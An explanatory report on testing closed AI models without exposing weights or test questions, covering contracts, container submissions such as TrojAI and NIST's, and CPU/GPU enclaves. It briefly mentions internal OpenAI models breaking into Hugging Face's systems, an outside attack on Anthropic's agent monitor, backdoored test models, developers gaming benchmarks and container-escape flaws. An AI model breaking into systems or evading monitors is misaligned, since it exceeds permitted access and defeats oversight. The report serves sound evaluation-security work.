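# Evaluating proprietary AI models in containers and secure enclaves without disclosing their weights

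## What each side must keep secret when an outsider tests a closed model

Developers of the most capable AI models rarely publish them. Customers can send requests to a closed, or proprietary, model and read its replies, but the model stays on computers the developer controls. Governments, insurers, investors and researchers want independent checks on what such a model can do and how safely it behaves. A small field of outside evaluators now provides these checks, including public bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute and private organisations such as METR.

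Testing a closed model risks exposing the model, which the developer wants to keep from outsiders, and the test, which the evaluator often wants to keep from the developer. Confidential evaluation covers the arrangements that let the test run anyway, from ordinary contracts to processors that encrypt their memory.

### Basic terms and a running example

A language model consists mostly of *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts until the model produces useful output. Anyone who copies the weights and the code to run them has the model. *Inference* means running the trained model on an input to get an output. A *test set* is the collection of questions an evaluator puts to a model, usually with an answer key or grading rules. A *benchmark* is a test set with a fixed scoring method, so that people can compare models.

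Four general computing tools recur throughout this subject. A *hash* is a short string that a standard formula computes from a file of any size. Changing a single character of the file changes the hash completely, so two people can compare hashes to confirm that they hold the same file without showing it to each other. A *digital signature* is a string computed from a message with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm who signed the message and that nobody has altered it since. A *container* packages a program with everything it needs and runs it in isolation from other programs, though the machine's administrator can still look inside. An *enclave* is a protected environment in which the processor encrypts the memory, so even the machine's owner cannot read it.

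Suppose a developer has a model with 744 billion weights and an evaluator has written 10,000 unpublished questions. At two bytes per weight, the model takes up about 1.5 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. The questions, at a hundred words each, take up about six megabytes. Both are easy to copy, and copying leaves the original in place, so the owner may never notice.

The simplest way to run the test is through the developer's API (application programming interface), which lets outside software send text to the model and receive its replies. The evaluator sends, say, 10,000 questions and grades the answers. The weights stay with the developer, but every question reaches the developer's servers in readable form. Alternatively, the evaluator could ask for the weights and run the model on its own machines. This keeps the questions private but puts the developer's main asset on hardware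 the developer does not control.

Developers have reason to worry that weights shared with outsiders will leak. In February 2023 Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent, according to *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), written for the British defence think tank RUSI. Some evaluators get direct access to weights for specialised work on a model's internals. But Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), who describe a test of a Google Gemini model inside an enclave in *Double Blind Evals*, know of no outside evaluator that has received a readable copy of a frontier model's weights to protect a benchmark.

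### What each side may want hidden, and from whom

The developer's first concern is to keep the weights from the evaluator, the public, and the *host* (whoever owns or administers the machine that runs the test) if the host is another company. It also wants to protect the architecture, meaning the number, size and type of the layers that the weights fill, and the inference code, which may contain trade secrets. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) add some less obvious items in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*. A developer may want to hide how it gets answers from the model, since using more computing power at that stage can improve performance. It may want to hide how its safeguards work, since a leaked description would help people get around them. It may also have a version of the model without safeguards. An evaluator measuring dangerous abilities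 needs that version, because when a model refuses a task, the evaluator can't tell whether it could have done it.

The evaluator's most important secret is its test questions, which it must keep from the developer as well as the public. Some questions are sensitive because a test of whether a model can assist a cyberattack may contain information that would help an attacker. The grading code and the choice of metric can also need protection. Bucknall and his co-authors compare the situation to that of Volkswagen, whose cars carried software that detected the official emissions test from the steering wheel's position, the speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure, and let the emission controls underperform outside the test. An AI developer could cheat more easily, since it usually knows when an evaluation is under way and runs the model on its own machines.

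Results can be sensitive for both sides. The developer may not want the public or a competitor to read a detailed account of its model's weaknesses. The evaluator may not want the developer to read the full transcripts, because the model's answers reveal a good deal about the test questions.

How much of this is at risk depends heavily on who runs the machine, because an administrator can ordinarily read anything in its memory. The table applies this to the running example.

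| Arrangement | Who could see the weights | Who could see the questions | Who could falsify the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| API under a no-logging contract | Developer | Evaluator; also the developer, which promises not to keep them | Developer, by serving a different model or altering answers; evaluator, by misreporting |
| Evaluator's staff on the developer's premises | Developer; also the visiting staff, as far as the developer allows | Evaluator; also the developer, if its machines run the test | Developer, which controls the machines; evaluator, by misreporting, though the developer has its own records |
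| Weights handed over | Developer and evaluator | Evaluator | Evaluator, with little chance of detection; developer, by handing over a model other than the one it sells |
| Container on the evaluator's machine | Developer; also the evaluator, if its administrator looks inside | Evaluator; also the developer, if the container can send data out | Evaluator, as administrator; developer, by submitting a special version |
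| Enclave | Developer, if the hardware and software work as intended | Evaluator, on the same condition and if the code inside cannot send data out | Neither side alone while the test runs, on the same conditions; developer, by loading a model other than the one it sells |

In all five arrangements, the developer can still submit a model that differs from the one its customers use. It can also make its results look better without substituting a model. Trask and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Singh and colleagues that one frontier laboratory tried 27 private variants of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking site, and then published the best scorer. Hiding the weights and the questions doesn't prevent either practice, and the evaluator needs separate evidence of which model it tested.

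Work on the developer's premises has become more common this year. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) describe two cases in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another outside research group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how internal models had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Physical controls make it safer to show visitors sensitive systems, although visitors may also come across secrets unrelated to their task. The arrangement has clear advantages over an API for studying a company's internal practices. It would do little to help the evaluator with 10,000 questions keep them secret, because the evaluator would be typing them into the developer's computers.

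### Contamination, and how much it inflates a score

Exposed test questions can lead to *benchmark contamination*, in which the questions get into a model's training data and the model recalls answers it should have had to work out. This can happen by accident, because developers train on enormous collections of web text, where benchmarks circulate. An evaluator's questions could also slip from a server's logs into a later training run. Xu and colleagues (2024), cited by Trask and colleagues, found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in roughly half of 31 models.

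Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*. They trained dozens of small models, of 34 million to 344 million parameters, on text that included from zero to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, which has 5,000 competition problems with solutions. Scores stayed near those of clean models up to ten copies, then jumped to the maximum at around 100. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed only the numbers, the contaminated models lost their advantage at every level of contamination. They had memorised the solutions and learned no more mathematics than the clean models.

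Much less contamination can matter when it comes late in training. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) compares versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model of about seven billion parameters, that received different further training. One version saw 15,000 clean examples and averaged 42.47% over six benchmarks. Another saw 10,000 clean examples plus three repetitions of the six benchmarks, and averaged 53.27%, a gain of 10.8 percentage points. The score rose from 21.67% to 40% on the 2025 edition of AIME, a mathematics competition, but did not change on another competition set. A version trained on 1.2 million clean examples averaged 61.18%, so contamination took less training but raised the average less than extensive clean training did.

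It is unclear how far this carries over to a model of 744 billion parameters, which is some two thousand times larger than the largest one that Schaeffer and colleagues trained. In their experiments, larger models gained more from a given number of copies but also lost the advantage sooner when training continued on fresh text, so the trend can't simply be extrapolated. Both experiments also supplied answers along with the questions. An evaluator who uses an API sends only the questions, so the developer would have to produce the answers, which a capable laboratory could certainly do. On this evidence, a single copy in a vast training corpus might barely change a score, while a few passes over the questions near the end of training could change it a lot.

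*When Large Language Models Know the Table* (2025), a paper on contamination in tabular data, argues that the main harm is losing the guarantee that makes a benchmark score interpretable, however much the score is inflated. That fits the Qwen result well. Someone who reads a score of 53% and cannot rule out contamination does not know whether the score without contamination would be 53% or 42%.

Benchmark makers already try to keep test questions secret. The creators of ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, keep one set of problems fully private. Bucknall and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3 model was tested on a separate "semi-private" set instead of the fully private one, because questions sent to a commercial API risk leaking.

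### The argument for privacy on both sides

Bucknall and colleagues turn these conflicts into a general claim: outside evaluation of closed models cannot be fully effective unless it protects both parties' secrets, and current practice mostly protects the developer's. They define the problem with sets. Each party has some information that it wants to keep private, and each requires some information from the other. A *mutual privacy problem* exists when both of these overlaps contain something:

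- developer's private information ∩ information the evaluator requires ≠ ∅
- evaluator's private information ∩ information the developer requires ≠ ∅

The symbol ∩ means "what the two sets share", and ∅ is the empty set. "Information" here includes assurances, such as confirmation that the evaluator tested the same version that customers use.

In the running example, the first overlap covers what the evaluator wants to know about the model: which version it is testing, and perhaps the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next word. These probabilities make scores more precise but can also reveal details of the architecture. The second overlap is less obvious, because the developer has no direct need to read the 10,000 questions. It does need assurance that the evaluator is keeping to the agreed limits and handling secrets properly, and it usually gets that by watching what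 the evaluator does, which exposes the questions. Enclaves and cryptography could remove much of this conflict if they let the developer verify good conduct without reading the test.

Current practice does not guarantee that both sides' secrets are protected. Some developers sell a "zero data retention" option, a promise to keep no record of what a customer sends. Bucknall and his co-authors say it is unclear whether outside evaluations use it, or whether anyone could verify that a developer honours it. Evaluators also have little leverage, since a developer that takes part voluntarily can withdraw if it dislikes the terms. Bucknall and his co-authors warn that badly drafted regulation could reverse this imbalance and force developers into disclosures that compromise the model's security.

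One possible remedy is a neutral intermediary who sees everything and tells each side only what it needs to know. This needs no new technology, but the developer would have to give up some control, and both sides would have to find somebody they trust.

### The case for relying on contracts

Many evaluators and developers rely on promises to protect their secrets. Even Trask and colleagues, most of whom work at Google or at OpenMined, the organisation behind the enclave software they used, acknowledge that contracts and no-logging rules "have long kept external test prompts confidential." Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, note that companies routinely show sensitive information, under controlled terms, to financial auditors, potential buyers, penetration testers (specialists hired to break into a client's systems) and product-testing laboratories. Charnock,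 Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, list the usual tools: non-disclosure agreements, temporary accounts that expire automatically, supervised reading rooms and personnel screening. They judge that such measures, together with technical ones, can probably contain the risks of deeper access, and that enclaves must become more efficient and less burdensome before anyone can rely on them at scale. Contracts also cover things that no enclave can, such as interviews with staff.

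Financial auditors and penetration testers sign agreements mainly to protect the client's secrets, and this works the same way when the client is an AI developer. The analogy fits less well for the evaluator's questions, which the developer must promise to protect. The developer would break that promise inside its own training pipeline, where the evaluator cannot look. Stolen weights may surface in public, as LLaMA's did, but a leaked question may leave no trace except a somewhat better score the next year. The developer could also leak questions by accident, for example through a misconfigured server.

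However, neither Bucknall and his co-authors nor Trask and his co-authors document a case in which a developer trained on test questions that it had promised not to keep. They argue only that nobody can check such promises. A contract is probably good enough for a routine test whose questions the evaluator can easily replace, but it is poor protection for a test that took experts years to write, or for a score that decides whether a model goes on sale.

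Bucknall and colleagues consider two objections to keeping tests secret. The first is that outsiders can't judge the quality of a test they can't inspect. The researchers reply that an accreditation body could vet evaluators, and that less sensitive tests could be more open. The second is that developers know their own models best, so secrecy keeps them from helping. After METR (then part of an organisation called ARC) audited an Anthropic model, Anthropic's staff wrote that they could have helped the auditors find more concerning behaviour had they known more about the method. Bucknall and colleagues would instead give evaluators more access and information, and accept that evaluators will sometimes rediscover what the developer already knew. Little is lost this way when the test is a fixed list of questions, but an open-ended search for dangerous behaviour could miss something, which is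 an argument for cooperation in that kind of work.

### Where law now asks for outside testing

Outside evaluation began as a voluntary practice, and legislators have started to write it into rules. In July 2025 the European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which explains how companies can meet the EU AI Act's obligations for the most capable general-purpose models. Companies that sign it agree to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations" (quoted in Charnock and colleagues' paper on embedded assessments). They must also give evaluators enough access, information, time and resources, including access to internal components and to versions without safeguards where appropriate. As Hurel and colleagues observe, the Code does not define "appropriate access" in practice, so companies and evaluators have to negotiate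 it.

Illinois has gone further than any other US state by requiring independent audits of large AI developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, a briefing from the law firm Skadden. From 1 January 2028, developers with annual revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations must hire an independent auditor every year. Comparable laws in California and New York do not require this. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that auditors will check whether companies follow their own published safety frameworks. A company could pass without any outsider testing its model on a secret test set, although its framework must describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic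 risks.

The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the final act, allows a developer to protect its trade secrets and security by requiring auditors to work on its premises and restricting their note-taking and copying. That clause does not give auditors a matching right to keep their test material from the developer.

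## Running a submitted container on the evaluator's own machines

An evaluator that does not want its questions to reach the developer's computers can ask the developer to send the model. The developer packs the model into a container, the evaluator runs the container on its own hardware, and the developer gets back a score. Government laboratories and the organisers of academic competitions have worked this way for more than a decade. This protects the test questions well, but it gives the evaluator a copy of the weights.

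### From sending out data to sending in programs

In machine learning competitions, the organisers usually publish the test inputs without the answers, and each team runs its own software on them and sends in the outputs for marking. Hanbury, Müller and colleagues called this *data to algorithms* in *Evaluation-as-a-Service* (2018), a white paper that first circulated in 2015. They argued for *algorithms to data*, where the test data stay on a central machine and the teams send their programs there.

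Their main reasons concerned the data. A realistic test of web search could need petabytes (millions of gigabytes), which is impractical to mail on hard disks. Twitter's terms of service forbade organisers from passing on tweets, and the owners of patient records usually did not trust automatic anonymisation, the only practical kind for large collections. Companies that recommend news in real time had little interest in results from an old, anonymised copy of their data.

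The teams had to trust the organisers with their programs. In VISCERAL, a European project on three-dimensional radiology images, each team received a *virtual machine*, a simulated computer that runs inside a real one, and installed its software there. When testing began, participants had to "relinquish control of the Virtual Machines to the organisers," as Hanbury and colleagues put it. The organisers locked the teams out and connected the machines to the hidden images.

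Evaluators now run many submitted models in containers because containers are lighter than virtual machines. Grand Challenge's *Algorithm Submission Guide*, for a current medical-imaging competition, describes a container that holds the trained model's architecture and weights, and the code to load a case and store the answer. The organisers run it on a closed set of images. *DEEP* (Gómez González, Domingo and Casacuberta, 2026) describes a program that automates this process for translation and text recognition using Docker, the most widely used container software. The program builds each team's container, puts the test file in one folder, collects the predictions from another and deletes the container image afterwards.

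Running the software also lets the organisers measure qualities that a file of answers can't show, such as speed. In a demonstration with eight openly available models and 1,418 English sentences, the best model scored 38.84 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation, and took 236 seconds. The runner-up scored 36.03 and took 871 seconds.

### One submission, step by step

Sapir, Diament and colleagues (2026) built *PhenoBench*, a benchmark that uses health measurements from a project with more than 13,000 participants. They cannot publish the participants' records, so they accept outside models as containers.

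The evaluator starts by publishing an *interface*, which fixes the command it will run, where the container will find its input and where it must write its output. For the running example of 10,000 questions, the interface could be as small as this:

```
run-model --input /data/questions.jsonl --output /results/answers.jsonl

one line of input:    {"id": "q00001", "prompt": "Which of these compounds ..."}
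one line of output:   {"id": "q00001", "answer": "B"}
```

The evaluator also sets limits on input, output and time. In *LLM Olympiad*, Cruz and Aji (2026) propose a sealed exam for language models, with example limits of 12,000 characters of input, 1,000 characters of output and 30 seconds per question. They also recommend deciding in advance how to score a timeout and whether to allow a second try at a failed question, because these small choices cause disputes later.

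Next, the developer builds the container and tests it on sample data. PhenoBench provides synthetic records with the same layout as the real ones, so a developer can find most errors without seeing anyone's health data.

The developer then submits the container image and identifies it by its *digest*, a hash of the image. Unlike a label such as "latest", which can later point to a different image, a digest matches only one image. The evaluator can therefore confirm that it is running exactly what the developer submitted, but not that customers use the same model.

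If the PhenoBench maintainers accept the image, they run it without network access. The container can read but not change the private data, and it writes its predictions to a separate folder. The maintainers check that the predictions have the right format and that their identifiers match those in the data. They publish only aggregate results. They do all of this manually and take only as many submissions as they can handle.

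A hidden run does not rule out earlier contamination. PhenoBench includes results from a model that encodes glucose readings and had trained on data from 1,178 people in the test set. The run itself would not have revealed this overlap, which Sapir and colleagues know about because the model's makers filed a list of the people in its training data.

### TrojAI and the trouble with packaging

The US government ran a much larger scheme of this kind for TrojAI, a programme that IARPA, the intelligence community's research agency, began in 2020. A *trojan* is a hidden behaviour that someone has planted in a model. The model works normally until a particular trigger appears in its input. Research teams under contract wrote programs to detect trojans, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the tests. The containers held these detectors, and the hidden test items were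 AI models. The testing team produced 19,264 models during the programme, with up to nine billion weights each, and planted trojans in roughly half.

NIST did not send the test models to the teams. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the programme's final report (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), explains that the programme wanted detectors that worked automatically, and that teams with access to the models could have adjusted their methods by hand or even solved the problems themselves. The teams might also have worked out how the trojans behaved by studying the models' inputs and outputs.

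NIST had the teams package their detectors with Singularity, since renamed Apptainer. Docker is more common, but Singularity can run a container without root permissions (full administrative control of the machine). It also stores the whole container in a single file that is easy to copy and archive. Academic groups like this convenience too. *Open Submission of Models for Large-Scale Benchmarking* describes a current scheme that runs a single submitted Apptainer file on the evaluator's computing cluster. Such easy copying would be a drawback for a developer who wants to keep its weights secret.

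To submit a detector, a team shared its container file with NIST through Google Drive. NIST's policy allowed no incoming connections to the test server, so a program on the server checked the Drive account about every ten minutes. When it found a new file, it copied the container to a virtual machine with its own processor cores, 128 gigabytes of memory and one GPU (graphics processing unit, the type of chip that runs most AI models). The server then disabled the internet link and started the run.

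According to NIST's *Submission* page, the server called the container once for each test model, and the container had to write a single number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the model had a trojan. NIST scored these estimates with *cross-entropy loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability that the detector gave to the correct answer, averaged over all models. If a result was missing or unreadable, NIST entered 0.5, for a loss of −ln 0.5 ≈ 0.69. An output of 0.95 gave a loss of 0.05 if the model had a trojan and 3.0 if it was clean. A crash therefore led to a much smaller loss than a confident mistake, but a larger one than a good answer.

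Crashes were common enough that NIST planned for them. Researchers often write code expecting to be able to step in when it fails, but these containers had to run unattended on the evaluator's machines. After a launch error, a team had to rebuild the container, upload it again, and wait for the server to detect it and post its next update before learning what had gone wrong. NIST therefore published a template and set aside two of the six virtual machines for quick trials on a small sample of public data. Official results also required a container that could retrain its detector on a new set of models, so that others could reuse it later. Teams could skip those software checks by submitting to a development track that used the same hidden data.

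TrojAI did not pin submissions by digest, so if a team overwrote its file while waiting in the queue, NIST ran the newer version and logged the change. This was convenient for researchers fixing bugs, but it would be a weakness in a test whose result had to refer to one exact file.

Reese and colleagues call the sequestered runs "crucial for blind testing", but also list the software engineering among the programme's difficulties. The programme is good evidence that an evaluator can keep a large test set hidden over several years. It is much weaker evidence about protecting a developer's secrets, because the teams were government contractors building research tools, and many published their methods.

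### Face-recognition software and the limits of encryption

NIST's face recognition tests are closer to evaluating a proprietary AI model because companies submit commercial products. By December 2019, NIST had tested nearly 200 algorithms from nearly 100 developers for differences between demographic groups, using more than 18 million photographs of more than eight million people.

The companies send NIST software libraries already compiled into machine code, and NIST runs them on its own machines. The division of roles is the same as with containers, although these libraries are not containers in the strict sense. According to NIST's *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024* (2024), a developer signs a participation agreement, adapts its software to a published interface, runs it through a validation package, encrypts the result and sends NIST a download link. In a 2017 prize challenge,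 NIST (2017) required its own run on the validation images to produce exactly the same outputs as the developer's run. This check catches differences between the two computers before they affect a score.

Each side has a public key and a private key. The company signs its package with its private key, so NIST can confirm who sent it. It then encrypts the package with NIST's public key, so anyone who intercepts it can't read it without NIST's private key. The participation agreement lists the *fingerprint*, or hash, of each side's public key, which makes it hard for an impostor to substitute a different key.

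This protection ends when NIST decrypts the package, which it must do to run the software. The same would be true of the 744-billion-weight model in the running example. The decrypted container image is an archive of ordinary files, so an administrator can unpack it and copy the weights without running the model. Compiling the code makes the program harder to understand, but the image must still contain the weights as data.

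An administrator can also copy the weights during the run. The weights normally pass through the container's memory on their way to the GPU, and an administrator can read that memory because the container's programs run as ordinary programs on the host's operating system. A virtual machine doesn't prevent this, because its memory is part of the host's and the host can save a snapshot of it. The administrator also controls the driver, the software that moves data to and from the GPU, and can use it to copy the weights back out.

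The developer could encrypt the weights inside the container, but the program would have to decrypt them to run the model, and an administrator could then read the key and the decrypted weights. Encrypted container images have the same weakness unless an enclave holds the key.

A face-recognition company therefore relies on NIST's promise to protect its submission. In one face-recognition agreement, NIST promises, as far as federal law allows, to protect submissions as "business proprietary information" and to take at least reasonable care. But under the agreement for a NIST fingerprint evaluation, participants agree not to bring claims related to the evaluation against any US government agency, or to seek compensation for materials and information they provide. A company that signed those terms and later found that a competitor had its model would struggle to recover its losses from NIST.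 In practice, its protection is mostly NIST's reputation, without which NIST would struggle to attract participants.

### Why frontier developers do not submit the same way

Face-recognition companies have a strong commercial reason to accept these terms. Many public and private buyers expect a NIST evaluation before they sign a contract, and some explicitly require one, according to Biometric Update's *What are NIST evaluation tests for facial recognition algorithms*.

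The additional risk is also small, because many of these companies already give their software to customers. NIST explains that it does not train the algorithms it tests because in real use they "are almost always shipped and used 'as is'". When a company that sells its software this way submits it to NIST, it gives one more organization a product that many others already have, and NIST is a government laboratory with no competing product.

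Developers of frontier AI models mostly sell access and keep the weights on computers they control. Sending a container to an evaluator would put a copy of the weights outside that protection. Each additional evaluator would hold another copy, with its own administrators and risk of a break-in, and some evaluators are small organisations without a government laboratory's security staff. Anyone who stole a copy could run the model without paying the developer and could try to remove its safeguards through further training. No customer contract compensates developers for that risk as a NIST result does for a face-recognition company, although the new rules on outside testing could change the incentive.

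GPU memory is another obstacle. After an upgrade, the TrojAI server had four GPUs with 40 gigabytes of memory each. The 1.5 terabytes of weights in the running example would need 38 such GPUs. Newer GPUs have more memory, but an evaluator would still need a much larger machine than most container schemes were built for.

The LLM Olympiad proposal assumes this reluctance. Cruz and Aji want organisers to keep the problems secret until the exam, make participants commit to a fixed model beforehand, test all the models with the same software and publish everything afterwards. The organisers would run only open-weight models as containers, where there is little to steal because the weights are already public. Developers of closed models would instead offer an *endpoint*, the online address of an API, and promise not to change the model behind it during the exam.

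Cruz and Aji would report the two groups separately because an endpoint gives less assurance. The developer could change the model behind it, pass questions to another system or use undisclosed tools. The organisers could repeat a few questions and look for inconsistencies, such as a model converting ¾ to 75% the first time and to 0.75% the second. This would reveal some changes, but a careful cheat could easily avoid detection, and a model whose answers normally vary could fail the check without any cheating.

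As with any API, the developer also sees every question. This is acceptable for the Olympiad, which uses each problem once and then publishes it, but not for an evaluator that wants to keep its 10,000 questions for next year's models. The proposal is also untested. Cruz and Aji describe it as a position paper and say that it needs a pilot.

PhenoBench already splits models in a similar way. It provides a route for containers, but Sapir and colleagues also tested 14 language models, most of them closed, including Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8. For these tests, they sent de-identified participant data to hosted versions of the models. Each task used data from 150 to 480 people in the development set, and none from the final test set. This was a sensible compromise, but it meant sending health measurements to the models instead of running the models where the data was held, and the results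 for the best-known models come from development data.

### Protecting the evaluator from the container

The evaluator also takes a risk by running somebody else's program, which might damage the machine or leak the test data. Reese and colleagues describe the TrojAI submissions as "somewhat untrusted code". NIST did not inspect the containers, but it required each team to name a contact at its institution whom NIST could call if something looked wrong.

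Cutting off the network is the most important precaution. The 10,000 questions take up about six megabytes, which an ordinary internet connection could send in about a second. Without a connection, the container can pass information to the developer only through what the evaluator returns.

NIST suppressed the containers' logs during the official TrojAI runs because a program could copy the test data into its log, where it normally records what it is doing. Developers need logs to find errors, and teams did get theirs from the trial servers, which held only public data. NIST also deleted each container's temporary files after every test model, which stopped the container from using them to pass information from one model to the next.

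A language model must be allowed much longer outputs than a trojan detector. At 1,000 characters each, 10,000 answers could total ten megabytes, more than the whole set of questions, so a malicious container could copy the entire test into its answers. This does no harm if the evaluator keeps the answers and releases only a score, but releasing full transcripts would reveal the test, and even permitted outputs can leak some information.

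A developer that could submit a new version every day might use the scores to adjust its software to the hidden test without ever seeing it. For its main face-recognition tests, NIST accepts one submission from each participant every four calendar months. TrojAI also imposed a waiting period between submissions. These limits also make it harder for a developer to try many versions and publicise only the best.

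Even with the network off, a malicious program might try to break out of its container. Containers on the same machine share the host's *kernel*, the core of the operating system that controls the hardware. A flaw in the kernel, or in the software that starts the containers, can let a program escape and take over the machine. GPUs add to the danger because the host needs extra software, running with administrative rights, to connect them to a container. Nvidia fixed critical flaws in its version of this software, the Container Toolkit, in 2024 and again in 2025. A specially built container image could exploit them to access the host's files and take control of the machine.

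Updates closed those holes only for evaluators that installed them, and more holes may well be found. If an evaluator had models from several developers on the same machine, a container that escaped could also steal another developer's weights.

TrojAI's virtual machines gave some protection against this. Each had its own kernel and GPU, so a program that escaped from its container would still have been inside a virtual machine with no internet connection. It would have had to exploit a second flaw to reach the host. Kata Containers and Google's gVisor offer similar barriers. Kata starts a small virtual machine for each container, and gVisor puts a substitute kernel between the program and the host's kernel. Both may run some programs more slowly, and an evaluator has to check that they work with its GPUs.

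All these barriers protect the host from the container, but none of them stops the host's administrator from reading the weights inside it, because the administrator controls the barriers.

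## How an enclave hides the weights from the owner of the machine

The processor encrypts the enclave's memory with a key that never leaves the chip, so the host's administrator can't read the weights. The host's operating system still manages that memory but can't read it either. A developer can therefore send its model to somebody else's machine, as long as it first checks that the machine really contains such an enclave.

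Older enclaves, such as Intel's SGX, protected a single program and had too little memory for most AI work. Newer ones protect an entire virtual machine, including its operating system, so existing software runs inside them almost unchanged. These are usually called *confidential virtual machines*. Intel and AMD support them in their server processors, under the names TDX and SEV-SNP. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, has its own system, Nitro Enclaves.

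### What the host can no longer read, and what it still controls

*Intel TDX Demystified* (Cheng, Ozga and colleagues, 2023) explains Intel's version from its public documentation and source code. Every virtual machine gets a different encryption key. The host's *hypervisor*, the program that creates and runs virtual machines, first chooses an unused key number. The TDX Module, a program signed by Intel that runs in a reserved part of memory, then has the processor generate a new key for that number. The key stays inside the memory-encryption hardware, and software can refer to it only by number.

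Data inside the processor is unencrypted because the processor has to compute with it. The hardware encrypts data in 64-byte blocks when it leaves for the main memory chips and decrypts it when it returns. Anyone who pulls out the memory chips and copies them gets only encrypted data. The hardware also marks each block that belongs to a protected virtual machine. If the host's operating system tries to read a marked block, the processor returns zeros.

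In AMD's design, a small security processor on the same chip manages the keys. The first generation encrypted only the virtual machine's memory. The second also protected the processor's registers whenever control passed to the hypervisor. The third, SEV-SNP, added a table recording which virtual machine owns each page of memory, so that the host can't corrupt pages, swap them or put back old copies.

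*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype evaluation system that uses AWS Nitro. A Nitro enclave has no permanent storage and starts with empty memory each time. Trask and colleagues point out that a cloud company renting out a machine with an Intel or AMD processor would have to collude with the chipmaker to get at the weights. Amazon, by contrast, both makes the Nitro hardware and runs the machines, and Schnabl and colleagues acknowledge that everyone involved has to trust it. Nitro therefore protects the weights much better from an evaluator who rents the machine than from Amazon.

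In all these systems, the host decides how much memory and processor time the enclave gets, and it can interrupt the enclave or shut it down at any moment. It also supplies the network connection, the disks and the clock, so the software inside has to treat everything it receives from them as untrusted. Data going to a disk or the network passes through shared memory, which TDX does not encrypt, so the software inside must encrypt the data first. The host in the running example could therefore stop the test or see that about 1.5 terabytes had arrived, but it could not read the data.

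### Getting the weights to the GPU

A large model runs mostly on GPUs, which lie outside the processor's encrypted memory. Nvidia's Hopper generation, best known for the H100, included the first commercial GPU with a confidential mode. The mode requires a confidential virtual machine on the CPU. Nvidia has published few details, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed the system by intercepting traffic between the GPU and its driver.

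A host can ordinarily read a GPU's memory and settings over PCIe, the link between the GPU and the CPU. In confidential mode, a firewall blocks the host from most of the settings and from the *compute protected region*, the large part of GPU memory that holds the model. Gu and colleagues tried all 4.2 million positions through which the host can read settings. The share that returned a non-zero value fell from 7.94% with confidential mode off to 0.02%, or 1,042 positions, with it on. Nvidia has not publicly explained the purpose of all 1,042.

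Sources disagree about whether the GPU also encrypts its own memory. *C8s* (2026), a design for running clusters of confidential machines, says that Nvidia's confidential mode does this. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), a performance study, says that the H100 does not encrypt its memory but its successor, the B100, does. Gu and colleagues support this account of the H100, describing data in GPU memory as readable while the GPU works on it. The weights on an H100 are still hard to reach. The firewall blocks software on the host, and the memory is in the same sealed package as the GPU chip, so an attempt to tap it would probably destroy the chip.

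The weights still have to cross the PCIe link, which the host can monitor. The GPU can't read the virtual machine's private memory, so the two sides exchange data through a *bounce buffer*, a stretch of ordinary memory that both of them, and the host, can access. The transfer works as follows:

1. At startup, the driver inside the virtual machine and the firmware on the GPU carry out a Diffie–Hellman key exchange, a standard method by which two parties arrive at the same secret without ever sending it. They derive 44 separate keys from this secret for different kinds of traffic.
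2. The driver encrypts a piece of the weights and places it in the bounce buffer, along with a tag computed from the encrypted data and the key.
3. The GPU fetches the piece, recomputes the tag to check that nobody has altered the data, and decrypts it into the protected region.

Data returning to the CPU takes the same route but is encrypted with a different key. Both sides also count the messages, according to the NVIDIA white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025). If the host records a message and sends it again later, the count no longer matches and decryption fails.

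Gu and colleagues found gaps in this protection. The driver encrypts the content of its commands to the GPU but leaves much of the accompanying bookkeeping data readable in shared memory. A host could use this data to follow the GPU's activity, and could perhaps make the GPU repeat or skip commands. They did not recover any weights this way. But the weights travel through CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on GPUs, and the relevant parts are closed source. They could only infer how CUDA protects the weights, and they list the security of that path as unknown. Outsiders can examine Intel's TDX Module much more closely because its source code is public.

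### Models that need several GPUs

An H100 GPU has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the running example's model would need at least 19 H100s. At first, a confidential virtual machine could use only one GPU. Nvidia later added a mode for Hopper servers that assigns all eight GPUs, and the four switches connecting them, to the same virtual machine. This mode encrypts traffic between the CPU and the GPUs, but not traffic over NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs, because encryption would slow it down. Someone who could tap the NVLink connections could read whatever the GPUs sent each other.

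The next generation, Blackwell, also encrypts NVLink, for up to eight GPUs. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) lists 183 gigabytes of usable memory on each B200, or 1,464 for a server with eight. The 744-billion-weight model takes up 1,488 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so it would be slightly too large. If it were compressed to one byte per weight, as is common when models are put to use, it would fit with plenty of room for the computation.

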